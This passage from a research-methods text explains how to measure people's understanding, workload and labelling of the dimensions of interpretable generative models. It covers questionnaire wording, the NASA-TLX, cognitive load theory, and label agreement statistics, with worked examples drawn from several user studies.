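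Suppose that A and B tried two sliders, liked what they saw and assumed the rest were similar, while C and D tried all five and found that two of them interfere with each other. The scale then ranks the four people in the wrong order for demonstrated understanding. Alpha is still 0.98 and can't reveal the problem, because its calculation uses only the ratings.

Alpha can also rise without the scale improving. Using nearly identical statements raises it, but the second and third statements in the example add little information to the first. Adding items also raises alpha. If every pair of items correlates at 0.3, alpha is about 0.56 for a scale with three items and about 0.81 for one with ten.

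Alpha requires more than one question, so Sauro and Dumas could not calculate it for the SEQ. They did compare the SEQ with other measures. Participants' average SEQ ratings had a correlation of about 0.6 in absolute value with a ten-item usability questionnaire given at the end of the session. This suggests that the SEQ captures part of how usable people find a product, which is different from how well they understand it.

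### Wording that changes the answer

The statement "I understood what many of the dimensions meant" is ambiguous because "many" has no fixed size. Ross and colleagues used it in their think-aloud study of digits, where five people worked with five sliders and another five with ten. For the semi-supervised model, average agreement was 3.6 with five sliders and 2.4 with ten. People may have understood the larger model less well. But someone who understood four sliders might reasonably call that "many" out of five and not out of ten, and so give the ten-slider model a lower rating for the same amount of understanding.

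It is also unclear what counts as a dimension. The semi-supervised model has buttons for choosing the digit as well as sliders, and some participants may have been thinking mainly of the buttons. A better question would be "For how many of the five sliders could you say what it does?", with a separate question about the buttons. Researchers can then compare the number and share of sliders that participants say they can explain across models of different sizes.

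The statement also assumes that the dimensions have meanings. The plain autoencoder averaged 1.4 among the people with five sliders, and a participant may have correctly worked out that none of its sliders has a meaning of its own. That participant could express this only by disagreeing with the statement, just as a confused participant would. This does little harm when comparing models, since such a model should get a low score either way. But if the aim is to measure how much a person has understood, a question about a slider should include the option "it has no single effect I can describe".

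Baer and colleagues found a similar fault in the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. They dropped two of its seven items because these assumed that participants knew how to use the model or how accurate it was, and their task involved neither. Shymanski and colleagues gave the statements about the agent and its explanations only to people who had received explanations. This avoided meaningless answers, but it also meant that they could not compare people with and without explanations on those statements.

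A leading item suggests which answer the researcher would like. For example, Shymanski and colleagues used the statement "The explanations from the agent gave me helpful insight to solve future scenarios", which is worded as praise. A more neutral version would be "How much, if at all, did the explanations help you with later scenarios?" The SEQ avoids this problem by naming both ease and difficulty.

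Another weakness of agree-disagree statements is that some people tend to agree with whatever they read. All nine of Shymanski and colleagues' statements are favourable, as are the items of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, so someone who habitually agrees will look like a satisfied user. This habit also raises alpha, because such a person rates every item highly.

Mixing favourable and unfavourable statements helps offset a tendency to agree with everything. If someone marks 4 out of 5 for all four items of Körber's understanding subscale, reverse-scoring the two unfavourable ones gives 4, 4, 2 and 2, which average to a neutral 3. But hurried participants may overlook a word like "unpredictably", and the researcher can't easily tell the resulting errors from real opinions. In a small study it is probably better to avoid agreement scales and ask questions with specific answers, such as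 a number of sliders or a choice between two models.

Some items combine two questions. If the statement is "The sliders were clear and useful", a participant who found them clear but useless has no good answer. Splitting the item in two adds a few seconds and lets the researcher see whether the problem was clarity or usefulness.

### Rating each slider or the whole model

A rating of the whole model can hide large differences between its parts. Suppose one participant rates her understanding of a model's five sliders as 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, and another rates a different model's sliders as 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4. Both sets average 3.4, but the first model has three clear sliders and two very confusing ones, while the second is moderately confusing throughout. The separate ratings show the first model's developer which two dimensions to work on.

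People's accuracy on the separate dimensions of the purpose-built models showed that real models can be just as uneven. One participant in the digit study said some dials "were easy to tell" while others were "more obscure".

Ratings of individual sliders can't capture how the sliders work together. A participant could rate each of the two diagonal sliders as clear without realising that moving the shape straight to the right takes both. To check for this understanding, the researcher has to ask about the combination, for example "Would you know which sliders to use to move the shape to the right?"

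Separate ratings also take longer. With three models of ten sliders each, one question per slider means 30 ratings, and people may start to answer mechanically. A reasonable compromise is to ask about each slider once, after the participant has finished with the model, and add a single question about the model as a whole. The model should stay on the screen while people answer, so that they don't have to rely on their memory of the slider numbers.

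### When to ask

Ross and colleagues' online participants rated the difficulty of each shape or curve model twice, once right after working with it and again at the end of the session. The researchers left the later ratings out of their main analysis because participants had commented that it was easy to forget the first model by then. They did publish the averages:

| Data and task | When people rated | Plain autoencoder | Variational autoencoder | Purpose-built |
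|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, reconstruction | After each model (1–7) | 6.93 | 6.20 | 4.20 |
| | At the end (1–5) | 4.07 | 4.07 | 2.67 |
| Curves, reconstruction | After each model (1–7) | 5.87 | 4.07 | 4.00 |
| | At the end (1–5) | 3.93 | 3.07 | 2.67 |
| Shapes, single dimension (traversals) | After each model (1–7) | 4.87 | 3.60 | 4.47 |
| | At the end (1–5) | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.07 |

In the reconstruction task, participants rated the purpose-built model easiest both times. But their later ratings for the shapes no longer differed between the two autoencoders, although they had done much better with the variational one. In the traversal task, they rated the plain autoencoder hardest at first and the purpose-built model hardest at the end, though these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

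Forgetting would explain the pattern. The models appeared in random order, so different participants would have half forgotten different models, which would blur the averages without consistently favouring any model. Ratings of the plain autoencoder for shapes also became much less uniform. Nearly everyone gave it the maximum at first, but at least four of the fifteen participants rated it below the maximum at the end.

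Another possible explanation is that the later scale had only five points, which left less room for distinctions. Participants may also have decided, after seeing all three models, that both autoencoders were about equally hard to understand. The averages can't show whether people had forgotten the models or were judging them with better information.

Rating each model immediately avoids the memory problem, but participants then rate the first model before they know what the others are like. Someone who rates its difficulty 6 out of 7 and then sees a much harder model has only one point left to show the difference. Answering the questions can also change how people work afterwards. A participant who is asked after the first model what the dimensions meant will probably look for meanings in the second. Researchers can reduce this effect by showing everyone the questions during practice.

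An even earlier rating, after every problem, can show which problems people find difficult. Chakraborty and colleagues had participants answer the SEQ after each egg and complete the longer questionnaires, including one on workload, after each block of three. The SEQ ratings showed that people found only the goose egg significantly harder than the practice egg. Sauro and Dumas make the same point about software. Their questionnaire at the end showed that people preferred one version, but only the ratings after each task showed which tasks were responsible. MeasuringU, Sauro's firm, uses ratings after a task to measure satisfaction with that task, and questionnaires at the end of a test to measure the overall impression.

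Ratings of understanding also depend on whether they come before or after a test. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people rated their own understanding of the system lower after being tested on it. Either rating is reasonable to collect. The earlier one shows the impression people would take away without a test, and the later one includes what they learned from trying to answer. Researchers who have room for one extra question should ask both times, and those who don't should at least use the same order for every model.

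When each participant works with two or three models, it is probably best to ask about difficulty and understanding right after each model, with identical wording, and to ask for a direct comparison at the end. During the comparison, participants should be able to reopen every model and move its sliders again. "Which of these would you find easiest to explain to someone else, and why?" is a better final question than a second round of difficulty ratings, because people can answer it by looking at the models again. If a participant's final choice contradicts her earlier ratings, the researcher can ask her about it before she leaves.

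## Measuring cognitive load and frustration

When participants rate a task as difficult, they may mean that they had to think hard, felt rushed or found the program annoying. Researchers often use several workload ratings to tell these apart. Cognitive load theory suggests that entangled models should get higher ratings, but they don't always.

### Why an entangled model should take more effort

John Sweller developed cognitive load theory in educational psychology to explain how the design of learning materials affects learners, whose working memory is limited. The load depends largely on how many elements a person has to consider in relation to each other. A person can learn ten foreign words one at a time, but has to think about several at once to put them in the right order in a sentence.

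Cognitive load theory distinguishes intrinsic load, which comes from the complexity of the material, from extraneous load, which comes from how it is presented. Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Precision Proactivity* that intrinsic load is lower for experts, who have stored groups of interacting elements in long-term memory and can treat each group as one unit. Earlier versions of the theory had a third category, germane load, for the work of learning. Sweller later redefined it as the capacity a person devotes to intrinsic load.

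Suppose each step of slider A moves a shape one square up and one square right, and each step of slider B moves it one square right. To move the shape four squares straight up, a participant has to raise A by four steps and lower B by four. She has to think about both sliders together, because A alone also moves the shape right. A disentangled model would have a slider for vertical position, and she would only need to raise it by four steps.

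With five sliders and five properties, a user has five links to learn if the model is fully disentangled and 25 if every slider affects every property. With ten of each, the second number rises to 100. Real models usually fall between fully disentangled and fully entangled. The theory predicts only which model should take more effort, not how many points a rating should rise for each extra link. The diagonal sliders in Ross and colleagues' variational autoencoder were harder than the sliders in this example because their effect was also nonlinear. Ross and colleagues suspect that people can understand a model with 100 dimensions only if they need to consider just a few at a time.

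Entanglement counts as intrinsic load when the person is trying to understand this particular model, because the mixed sliders are part of what they are studying. If they want to learn how the shapes vary, the load is extraneous, since the sliders are a poor way to present five simple properties.

The prediction also assumes that participants try to work out what the sliders do. Someone who doesn't try may find even an entangled model undemanding.

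### The NASA Task Load Index

The usual questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s. Participants fill it in after a task, giving six ratings from 0 to 100 in steps of five. Engineers used such ratings to find out how much a flight manoeuvre demanded of a pilot. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) reports that 522 papers at CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, used the NASA-TLX between 2006 and 2024.

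| Subscale | What participants rate | Possible source in a slider task |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking the task required | Working out how sliders combine |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it required | Repeated dragging with a mouse |
| Temporal demand | How rushed they felt | A time limit |
| Performance | How well they did, from good (0) to poor (100) | Problems they couldn't solve |
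| Effort | How hard they had to work to do as well as they did | Trying many settings |
| Frustration | How discouraged, irritated or stressed they felt | Sliders that undo each other's work |

In the original procedure, participants also weight the subscales. They see all 15 possible pairs and choose the member of each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose a subscale, from 0 to 5, is its weight:

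weighted score = sum of (rating × weight) / 15

The raw version leaves out the pairs and takes the plain average of the six ratings. Here is one participant's score worked out both ways:

| Subscale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Performance | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
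| Frustration | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Total | 330 | 15 | 1,050 |

The raw score is 330 / 6 = 55, and the weighted score is 1,050 / 15 = 70. The weighted score is higher because this participant gave no weight to physical demand, which she rated very low, and the most weight to mental demand. Another participant could give the same six ratings but give the most weight to time pressure, then performance, effort, mental demand and frustration. His raw score would also be 55, but his weighted score would be about 59.

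The weights also affect comparisons between models. If a second model lowers both people's frustration ratings by 30 points and changes no other ratings, both raw scores fall by 5, but the first person's weighted score falls by 8 and the second person's by 2.

### Whether to collect the weights

Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, used the NASA-TLX to measure the workload of completing the NASA-TLX. Participants read a chart and rated the workload with one of three versions of the questionnaire. The short version was the raw NASA-TLX, the long version showed the 15 pairwise comparisons one after another, and the medium version showed them all on a single page. All participants then used the full NASA-TLX to rate the questionnaire they had just completed.

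The group that completed the long version of the questionnaire had an average weighted score of 65.29 for the chart task. The raw average of their ratings was 51.81, close to the short-version group's 50. The higher score therefore came almost entirely from the weights, because people gave more weight to mental and temporal demand. The long version took a median of 156 seconds, compared with 81 for the short version, and median frustration with the questionnaire was 70, compared with 40.

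This is weak evidence about how much the long version bothers people. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo describe the study as crowdsourced, but they recruited by email from visualization research groups and offered no payment. Only 20 people finished: ten with the short version, seven with the long and three with the medium.

Pahr and Di Bartolomeo recommend keeping the weights, preferably on a single page, because they show what each person found burdensome. They add that participants need to weight the subscales only once for each type of task, so the extra time matters less in a long session. But the 13-point gap doesn't show which score is more accurate, because there was no other measure of workload to compare them with. Hart's own review, 20 years after the questionnaire appeared, covered 29 comparisons. The raw version was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive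 in the rest.

For a study with ten participants, the raw version seems good enough. Researchers could better use the minute it saves to ask what made the task demanding, which gives them similar information in the participant's own words. With either version, they should state how they calculated the score. Kuo and colleagues, for example, add up the six ratings without dividing by six, so their scores run from 0 to 600.

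### What a single score hides

In 2025, Babaei and colleagues questioned the use of the NASA-TLX in human–computer interaction on theoretical and methodological grounds. The most relevant theoretical problem here is that the questionnaire comes from engineering and applied psychology, not from Sweller's cognitive load theory. Kuo and colleagues observe that papers using the NASA-TLX often cite Sweller's theory, but none of the questionnaire's six ratings separates intrinsic from extraneous load.

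Kuo and colleagues had 162 people each do one of three computer tasks in three versions: a plain one, one with a more complex task and one with a worse presentation. In the shopping task, the more complex version added constraints, such as an item sold only in packs of four. The badly presented version hid product names until the user pointed at them and explained the sizes in a separate guide. On the scale from 0 to 600, average workload was 122 for the plain version, 158 for the more complex one and 201 for the badly presented one. Someone who saw only the score of 201 could not tell whether to simplify the task or redesign the page. Similarly, a researcher who gets a high score for an entangled model cannot tell from the score alone whether the entanglement or awkwardly arranged sliders caused it.

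The main methodological objection is that a total can conceal changes in its parts, a concern that Pahr and Di Bartolomeo attribute to Kosch and colleagues. The egg-cooking study by Chakraborty and colleagues may be an example. These are the averages for all 213 participants, with the ratings on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly cooked eggs | 29% | 54% |
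| Mental demand | 64.8 | 58.6 |
| Effort | 64.3 | 57.7 |
| Frustration | 49.3 | 41.6 |
| Performance | 37.4 | 54.4 |

Mental demand and effort fell significantly, but the overall raw score did not change significantly. The direction of the performance rating may explain this. Chakraborty and colleagues treat its rise as an improvement, so a high number seems to mean good performance, the reverse of the standard questionnaire. If they averaged it in without reversing it, the 17-point improvement would have counted as extra workload and cancelled most of the combined 20.5-point drop in the other three ratings. Assuming that physical and temporal demand stayed the same, the overall score would drop by only about 0.6 points, compared with about 6 if performance were reversed.

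Even on the standard form, people can easily misread the performance scale, because a low rating means they did well, while on the other five scales it means the task was less demanding, effortful or frustrating. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo found that performance ratings varied widely in most of their conditions, which they take as a sign of confusion. They recommend showing each subscale's definition on screen whenever people rate it. Researchers should also report all six ratings separately, at least in a table.

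### Load with and without explanations

The lower mental demand in the egg study fits cognitive load theory, because the explanations told people which settings to leave alone, so they had fewer interacting settings to think about. That would make the task easier even for someone who learned nothing about how the cooker works. Practice could also explain part of the change, as with the ratings of understanding.

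Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found no such reduction. Their 28 participants, mostly radiologists and oncologists, looked at ultrasound images of breast tissue and diagnosed each as healthy, benign or malignant. After a first round without help, they saw an AI system's suggestions in four stages, always in this order:

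1. the suggested diagnosis alone;
2. the probability of each possible diagnosis as well;
3. the suspected location of the tumour as well;
4. areas of high and low confidence within that location.

After ten images at each stage, participants rated mental demand and stress from 1 to 5, using two questions from the NASA-TLX. Mental demand was 0.04, 0.18 and 0.11 points lower in the three later stages than with the suggestion alone, but none of these differences was significant. Stress was 0.21, 0.39 and 0.21 points higher, and only the 0.39-point increase at stage 3 was significant (p = 0.015).

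Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that locating the tumour added to people's stress and that the most detailed explanation raised mental demand. Their estimates don't support the second conclusion, because mental demand at stage 4 was slightly lower than at stage 1 and higher only than at stage 3, by 0.07 points. The result for stress is also uncertain. They tested six differences, and the p-value of 0.015 is above the usual corrected threshold for six tests, which is about 0.008 (0.05 / 6). Because the stages came in a fixed order, tiredness or harder images could also have raised stress.

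Still, an explanation could plausibly make clinicians more anxious without making them think harder. For example, a doctor might worry about the diagnosis if the explanation highlights a tumour she can't see herself. The two ratings would show this, but their average might not.

### Low effort without understanding

The ten students who thought aloud in Ross and colleagues' digit study filled in the raw NASA-TLX after each of three models. With the semi-supervised model, they tended to know which slider to use. One student described starting with the sliders they understood and having an idea of which way to move them. With the plain autoencoder, another student tried hard to work out what the sliders meant, failed, and reluctantly resorted to "finicking with the dials".

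Students who didn't understand the sliders commonly resorted to adjusting them one at a time to raise the agreement percentage. Ross and colleagues compare this to gradient ascent, a mathematical method that moves towards a maximum by repeatedly taking steps that increase a value.

The two sliders from the earlier example show why this is slow. The target is four squares straight up. Suppose the score rises as the shape gets closer to it.

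1. The participant raises A. The shape moves diagonally, and the score peaks after two steps, when the shape is two squares up and two to the right.
2. She lowers B until the score peaks again. The shape is now directly below the target and two squares away.
3. Going back to A and then B leaves it one square away, and the next round leaves it half a square away.

Someone who understands the sliders needs only two moves. The searcher needs six to get within half a square, but she has to attend to only one slider and one number at a time. One student called this strategy "less mentally demanding" and said it left enough attention to hold a conversation.

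According to cognitive load theory, people trying to understand an entangled model should have to put in more effort. But once they stop trying, their load may fall below that of people using a model they understand. Ross and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why effort ratings distinguished the models less well than ratings of frustration, understanding and performance. This explanation is plausible but rests on remarks from a few people. Only five students worked with each number of sliders, so the weaker result for effort could also be due to chance.

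A single rating at the end of a task may combine phases with different mental demands. Suppose a student works on a model for ten minutes. She spends the first three trying to understand the sliders, at a mental demand of 90, and the other seven searching blindly, at a demand of 30. If her final rating reflects the average over time, it will be 48. Another student who steadily applies what he understands, at a demand of 50, will give almost the same rating.

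Records of slider movements can help distinguish students who understand the sliders from those who search blindly. In Ross and colleagues' study, people who understood the sliders could often set them in a single pass because they knew in advance which way to move each one and roughly how far, while blind searchers went through the whole set many times. A researcher could count how often each person returns to a slider and compare the count with the effort rating. A low effort rating with many returns suggests a blind search. But a careful person may also return to a slider for fine adjustments, so it is worth watching a few recordings before relying on the count.

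### Where frustration comes from

Frustration persists when people stop trying to understand a model. The student who found the blind search undemanding also found it "really annoying" to work through the sliders systematically when none of them had a clear meaning. Frustration is therefore probably a better sign than effort of whether people have given up on a model.

But people can be frustrated with things other than the model. In the digit study, one source was the agreement percentage. The program turned every pixel black or white and calculated:

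agreement = pixels that are white in both pictures / pixels that are white in either

Two pictures of the digit 1, each a vertical stroke two pixels wide, look nearly identical when one stroke is a single pixel further to the right. However, the strokes share only one of the three pixel columns they cover together, so agreement is 33 percent, below the 75 percent participants needed. If the strokes are two or more pixels apart, agreement is 0, so moving one from ten pixels away to three does not change the score.

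This may be why most of the students complained about the percentage. They were frustrated that, early in a problem, it seemed unrelated to their progress. They seldom reached the threshold with pictures that still looked different to them, so the percentage was mainly a problem before that point.

Frustration with the score probably doesn't cancel out completely when the models are compared, even though they all used the same score, because blind searchers rely on it for every decision, while people who understand the sliders can mostly go by the pictures. A misleading score would therefore frustrate people most with the least understandable model and exaggerate its disadvantage. Asking "What frustrated you most?" right after the rating would help separate frustration with the score from frustration with the model. Researchers could also have a few people try the models with a different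 score before the study.

### Effort that comes with learning

High effort isn't always a bad sign either. In a 2019 study of university physics classes, Deslauriers and colleagues compared active sessions, in which students worked on problems themselves, with polished lectures on the same material. Students learned more in the active sessions but felt they had learned less. Deslauriers and colleagues attribute this partly to the greater mental effort of active learning, which students seem to have taken as a sign of poor learning.

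This is a concern for studies that compare two ways of explaining the same model. Moving sliders to match a target is more like the active class, while looking at prepared examples is more like the lecture. Participants could rate the examples as less effort and say they understood more, yet have learned less about the model. Researchers would have to give both groups the same test afterwards to detect this.

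The result applies less well when comparing two models on the same task. The physics students had the same material in both kinds of class, and their extra effort went into something they could learn. An entangled model may contain little that a person could learn in ten minutes, however hard they try. With the shapes, people solved far fewer problems on the plain autoencoder and rated it hardest, so the added difficulty did not improve performance. High effort is more promising if people do better on later problems, as they did most consistently with the purpose-built and semi-supervised models. With the plain autoencoders, performance sometimes got worse, perhaps because people gave up.

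### Measuring load without a questionnaire

Researchers can also estimate load from what people do, from their bodies, or from the material itself.

| Method | What researchers measure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Second task | How fast people respond to a tone while doing the main task | The tones add to the load |
| Response time | How long each problem takes | People who give up early look fast |
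| Body signals | Pupil size, heart activity or brain signals | Special equipment, and no agreement on the best signal |
| Structure of the explanation | How many elements a reader has to take in | The same value for every reader |
| Transcripts | How complex and disorganised a conversation is | Much preparation for each subject |
| Simulated participants | The ratings that a language model predicts | Errors about what burdens people |

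The second task, responding to a tone, is based on the assumption that people have less attention left for the tone when the main task is demanding. It could detect a blind search, since a person who can hold a conversation while moving sliders should also respond quickly to a tone. But it would interfere with a study where participants already have to talk while they work.

Response times are easy to collect but hard to interpret. In Ross and colleagues' reconstruction task with curves, people took an average of 99 seconds per problem with the plain autoencoder, 53 with the variational one and 70 with the purpose-built formula. They solved more problems with the formula than with the variational autoencoder, even though they took longer. This may be partly because they could skip a problem after 30 seconds, so a short time could mean that they had solved the problem quickly or given up on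 it. Researchers should report times for solved and skipped problems separately.

Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also respond to brightness, which is awkward when participants are enlarging white shapes on a black background.

In COGAM (2020), Abdul and colleagues calculated cognitive load from the explanation itself. They counted the visual chunks a reader has to take in from a chart explaining a model, and checked the count against the time people needed to read such charts. Designers can use this method to compare charts before showing them to anyone. For a slider model, an equivalent might be the number of links between sliders and properties. But researchers can count these links only when they know the true properties, which they don't for the digits, and the count doesn't measure whether a participant tried to learn the links.

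Lepine and colleagues used transcripts of 34 finance professionals working on a company valuation with the language model GPT-4o to estimate intrinsic and extraneous load for each part of the task. Higher load of either kind was associated with lower-quality work, and the association was about three times as strong for extraneous load. Unlike the NASA-TLX, this method follows load from one message to the next without interrupting people. However, researchers have to break down the task and map its concepts again for every new subject. Lepine and colleagues also stress that their figures are indirect estimates, not measurements of what people experienced.

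The newest approach is to have a language model predict the ratings. Kuo and colleagues gave the three tasks from their study to agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents matched people's ratings most closely when they were instructed to imagine being human and actually carried out the task. Under those conditions, the correlation with people's average ratings was highest, at 0.834, for a task in which participants questioned a chatbot to solve a mystery.

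That figure is less impressive than it looks because it covers all six subscales together. An agent that rated physical demand low and mental demand higher for every computer task would get a fair correlation, even if it couldn't tell the versions of a task apart. The agents rated the two harder versions above the plain one in every task, but they often differed from people on which was worse. In the shopping task, the poor presentation raised people's scores by 79 points and the more complex task raised them by 37. The best-matching agents' scores rose by 32 and 66. Those agents had failed to mention that product names were hidden until the user pointed at them.

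The agents also reversed the order in an email-drafting task, where the difference between the two versions was small for people. Kuo and colleagues repeated that task with Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5 and got the same reversal. They advise caution when using agents to compare variations of a task, and this applies to comparing two slider models. Simulated ratings could help find an obviously tiring step before a study begins, but they can't replace participants' ratings for determining which model people find harder.

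### Reading load together with performance

Researchers can interpret ratings of cognitive load much better if they also know how well participants performed the task. The NASA-TLX ratings of mental demand and effort suit this comparison best, because the total score includes participants' ratings of their own performance, and comparing it with actual performance would be partly circular. No general threshold separates high load from low, so "high" and "low" should be relative to the same person's ratings of another model after the same task.

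| Load | Performance | Most likely reading | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Good | People understood the model, or the task didn't require it | Whether they can solve a new kind of problem without a score to watch |
| High | Good | People coped by working hard, and may have been learning | Whether later problems take less effort |
| Low | Poor | People gave up, searched blindly or wrongly thought they had succeeded | Slider records, frustration and how well they think they did |
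| High | Poor | People tried and failed | Whether the model, the controls or the instructions were to blame |

The third case is the easiest to misread when choosing between two models, because the model that people had stopped trying to understand would look better on effort ratings alone. A participant can also move from the fourth case to the third during a session, as the student who resorted to "finicking with the dials" seems to have done. A quick rating of mental demand after the second or third problem, and another at the end, would show the change.

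## Asking people to name a model's dimensions

If a participant labels a dimension's slider "thickness", a researcher can compare that label with other people's and test it against the model. A rating of 5 out of 5 for understanding doesn't show what the participant thinks the slider does. Labels contain more information than ratings, but they take more work to score. The researcher has to check how many people labeled each dimension (coverage), how many of those labels mean the same thing (agreement), and whether the labels describe what the dimension does (correctness).

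### Collecting the labels

In the digits task, Ross and colleagues put an empty text box next to each control. Participants could type anything in it, which also helped them remember what they had found. The researchers encouraged the ten think-aloud students to label dimensions if they could, and published all the labels.

Participants who fill in the boxes during the task, rather than answering afterwards, can move the slider again if they are unsure about a label. But the boxes also prompt people to look for meanings, so effort ratings from a study with boxes are not comparable with ratings from a study without them.

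A participant may leave a box empty because she didn't try the slider, saw no effect, saw an effect she couldn't describe, or ran out of time. Each student worked on a model for at most ten minutes or seven problems, so those with ten sliders had about half as much time per slider as those with five. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by adding three options under each box: "not tried", "no visible effect" and "an effect I can't describe". They should also let people revise their labels at the end, and keep the earlier versions.

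### How many people wrote a label

Each of the plain autoencoder's five sliders got a label from one of five participants, which is 20 percent coverage. The labels included "thickness", "stretch" and "791". Ross and colleagues report that only 20 percent of participants could label any of this model's dimensions, so one participant probably wrote all five labels. Coverage would also have been 20 percent if each participant had labelled a different slider, but then everyone would have found something to name. It therefore helps to report how many people labelled at least one dimension as well.

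For the β-TCVAE and the semi-supervised model, all participants labelled at least one dimension. Ross and colleagues report at least 80 percent coverage for every dimension of the five-slider versions, but their table lists only three labels for each of four β-TCVAE sliders, which would be 60 percent coverage.

High coverage doesn't mean that people understood the model, because the label "791" counts as much as "thickness", and a conscientious participant may fill in every box with a guess.

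### How many labels mean the same

All five students labeled one of the semi-supervised model's sliders: "ccw", "LR Skew", "Rotation", "rotate" and "skew rotate cw/ccw". The abbreviations presumably stand for clockwise, counterclockwise and left–right. To measure agreement, a coder has to decide which labels mean the same thing.

Suppose the coder treats all of them as rotation except "LR Skew". Five labels form 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs, and the four matching labels form 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs, so agreement is 60 percent. Other decisions give very different results:

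| Coder's decision | Sizes of the groups | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Skew and rotation mean the same | 5 | 10 of 10 |
| Only "LR Skew" is different | 4, 1 | 6 of 10 |
| The two labels that mention skew belong together | 3, 2 | 4 of 10 |
| Each label that mentions skew has its own meaning | 3, 1, 1 | 3 of 10 |
| Only identical words match | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 of 10 |

Skewing a digit pushes its top sideways and keeps horizontal lines horizontal, while rotating it tilts those lines. The difference hardly matters to someone who wants to make a 7 lean less. One sensible rule is to merge two labels if people would use the slider the same way whichever label they followed. The researcher should write down the rule before reading the labels.

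Ross and colleagues judged for themselves which labels were consistent. They mention neither blind coding nor an agreement coefficient, and they expected the semi-supervised model to be the most interpretable. But they published the labels, so anyone can code them again.

To get a figure for a whole model, the researcher can take each label in turn, calculate what share of the other labels on the same slider match it, and average these shares. For a single slider, this gives the same result as counting pairs. Here is one possible coding of the five-slider models:

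| Model | Labels given | Average coverage | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 5 of 25 | 20% | Can't be calculated |
| β-TCVAE | 16 of 25 | 64% | 13% |
| Semi-supervised, sliders only | 21 of 25 | 84% | 37% |

Each slider of the plain autoencoder has at most one label, so there are no labels to compare. Under this coding, the only matches for the β-TCVAE are "3-5-6" with "3-5-blob", and "6-7" with "7-6?". The semi-supervised model has four labels for rotation, three for a shift between top and bottom, three for width and two for line thickness. Another coder could easily get different percentages, though the semi-supervised model would probably still have the highest agreement. The table omits that model's buttons for choosing the digit, which four students labelled "number", "Digit", "Class" and "digit". Counting these would raise agreement to 47 percent.

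The β-TCVAE labels also show how people's understanding differed. "3-5-6" seems to list the digits that appear as the slider moves, while "rotate" describes a change that could apply to any digit. Ross and colleagues take the less consistent labels as a sign that the β-TCVAE's sliders are more entangled with the digit.

People can agree on a name for each slider even when two of the names are too similar to tell the sliders apart. Students called one slider of the semi-supervised model "thickness" and another "Thick", so someone who wants a bolder line wouldn't know which to use. A researcher can check for this problem by giving people the full list of labels and asking them to match each one with its slider.

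### When people agree on "nothing"

In the ten-slider models, the penalty used in training left some dimensions with little effect on the picture. Three of the β-TCVAE's sliders got only labels such as "nothing", "ignore", "no" and "x", which all seem to mean the same thing. These labels make up 14 of the model's 33.

Suppose a coder also merges the labels about numbers (including the abbreviation "numb"), thickness and rotation into one category each, and treats all other labels as different. Agreement for the whole model is then 63 percent. Excluding the three inactive sliders lowers agreement to 35 percent and average coverage from 66 to 54 percent.

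These students apparently knew which sliders they could ignore, which is useful. But their agreement doesn't show that they could name what the active sliders do. A model with nine inactive sliders and one active one could score very high on agreement even if people understood almost nothing about the active one.

Researchers should therefore report active and inactive dimensions separately. To classify the dimensions without using the labels, they can have a program move each slider across its range from many starting pictures and measure how much the pictures change. They should choose the cut-off between active and inactive before looking at the labels.

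### Blind coders and chance agreement

Coding is less likely to favour the expected model if the coders don't know which model a label came from. The researcher can mix the sets of labels from all models, remove the model names, and have two people independently decide which labels within each set match. Coders may still recognise a model if several of its labels are "nothing", but blinding takes little effort.

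Some of the coders' decisions will match by chance, so a chance-corrected coefficient is more informative than the percentage of identical decisions. Most such coefficients have this form:

coefficient = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict. Cohen's kappa is the usual version for two coders. Suppose they judge 40 pairs of labels:

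| | Coder B: same | Coder B: different |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: same | 14 | 6 |
| Coder A: different | 2 | 18 |

The two coders agree on 32 of the 40 pairs, or 80 percent. Coder A says "same" for half of the pairs and coder B for 40 percent. If their decisions were unrelated, both would say "same" for 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 percent of pairs and "different" for 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent, so the expected agreement is 50 percent. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

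This kappa measures how well the coders agree about the labels. It can be perfect even when the participants disagree about the model, for example if both coders judge that five participants wrote five different things.

Participants' labels can also match by chance. Thickness and rotation are obvious guesses for handwritten digits, so even people who never touched the sliders would sometimes write the same label. Krippendorff's alpha, which is unrelated to Cronbach's, corrects for this and allows for labels left blank. It compares the observed agreement, which is the average used above, with the expected agreement, which is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the whole model mean the same thing.

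For the ten-slider β-TCVAE, the expected agreement is 21 percent, which gives an alpha of (0.63 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.53. With only the active sliders, the expected agreement is 11 percent and alpha is (0.35 − 0.11) / (1 − 0.11) = 0.27. The correction for chance doesn't remove the effect of the inactive sliders, because people agreed about them far more often than by chance. With five participants, either value could change considerably if one person had answered differently.

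### Checking whether a label is correct

Ross and colleagues argue that students didn't just have an illusion of understanding, because they gave similar labels. This is good evidence that students weren't each inventing a meaning, since people who do so independently should rarely invent the same one. It is weaker evidence against an illusion they all share. The ten people in the earlier example who saw only circles would all label the rotation slider "nothing", even though it controls rotation.

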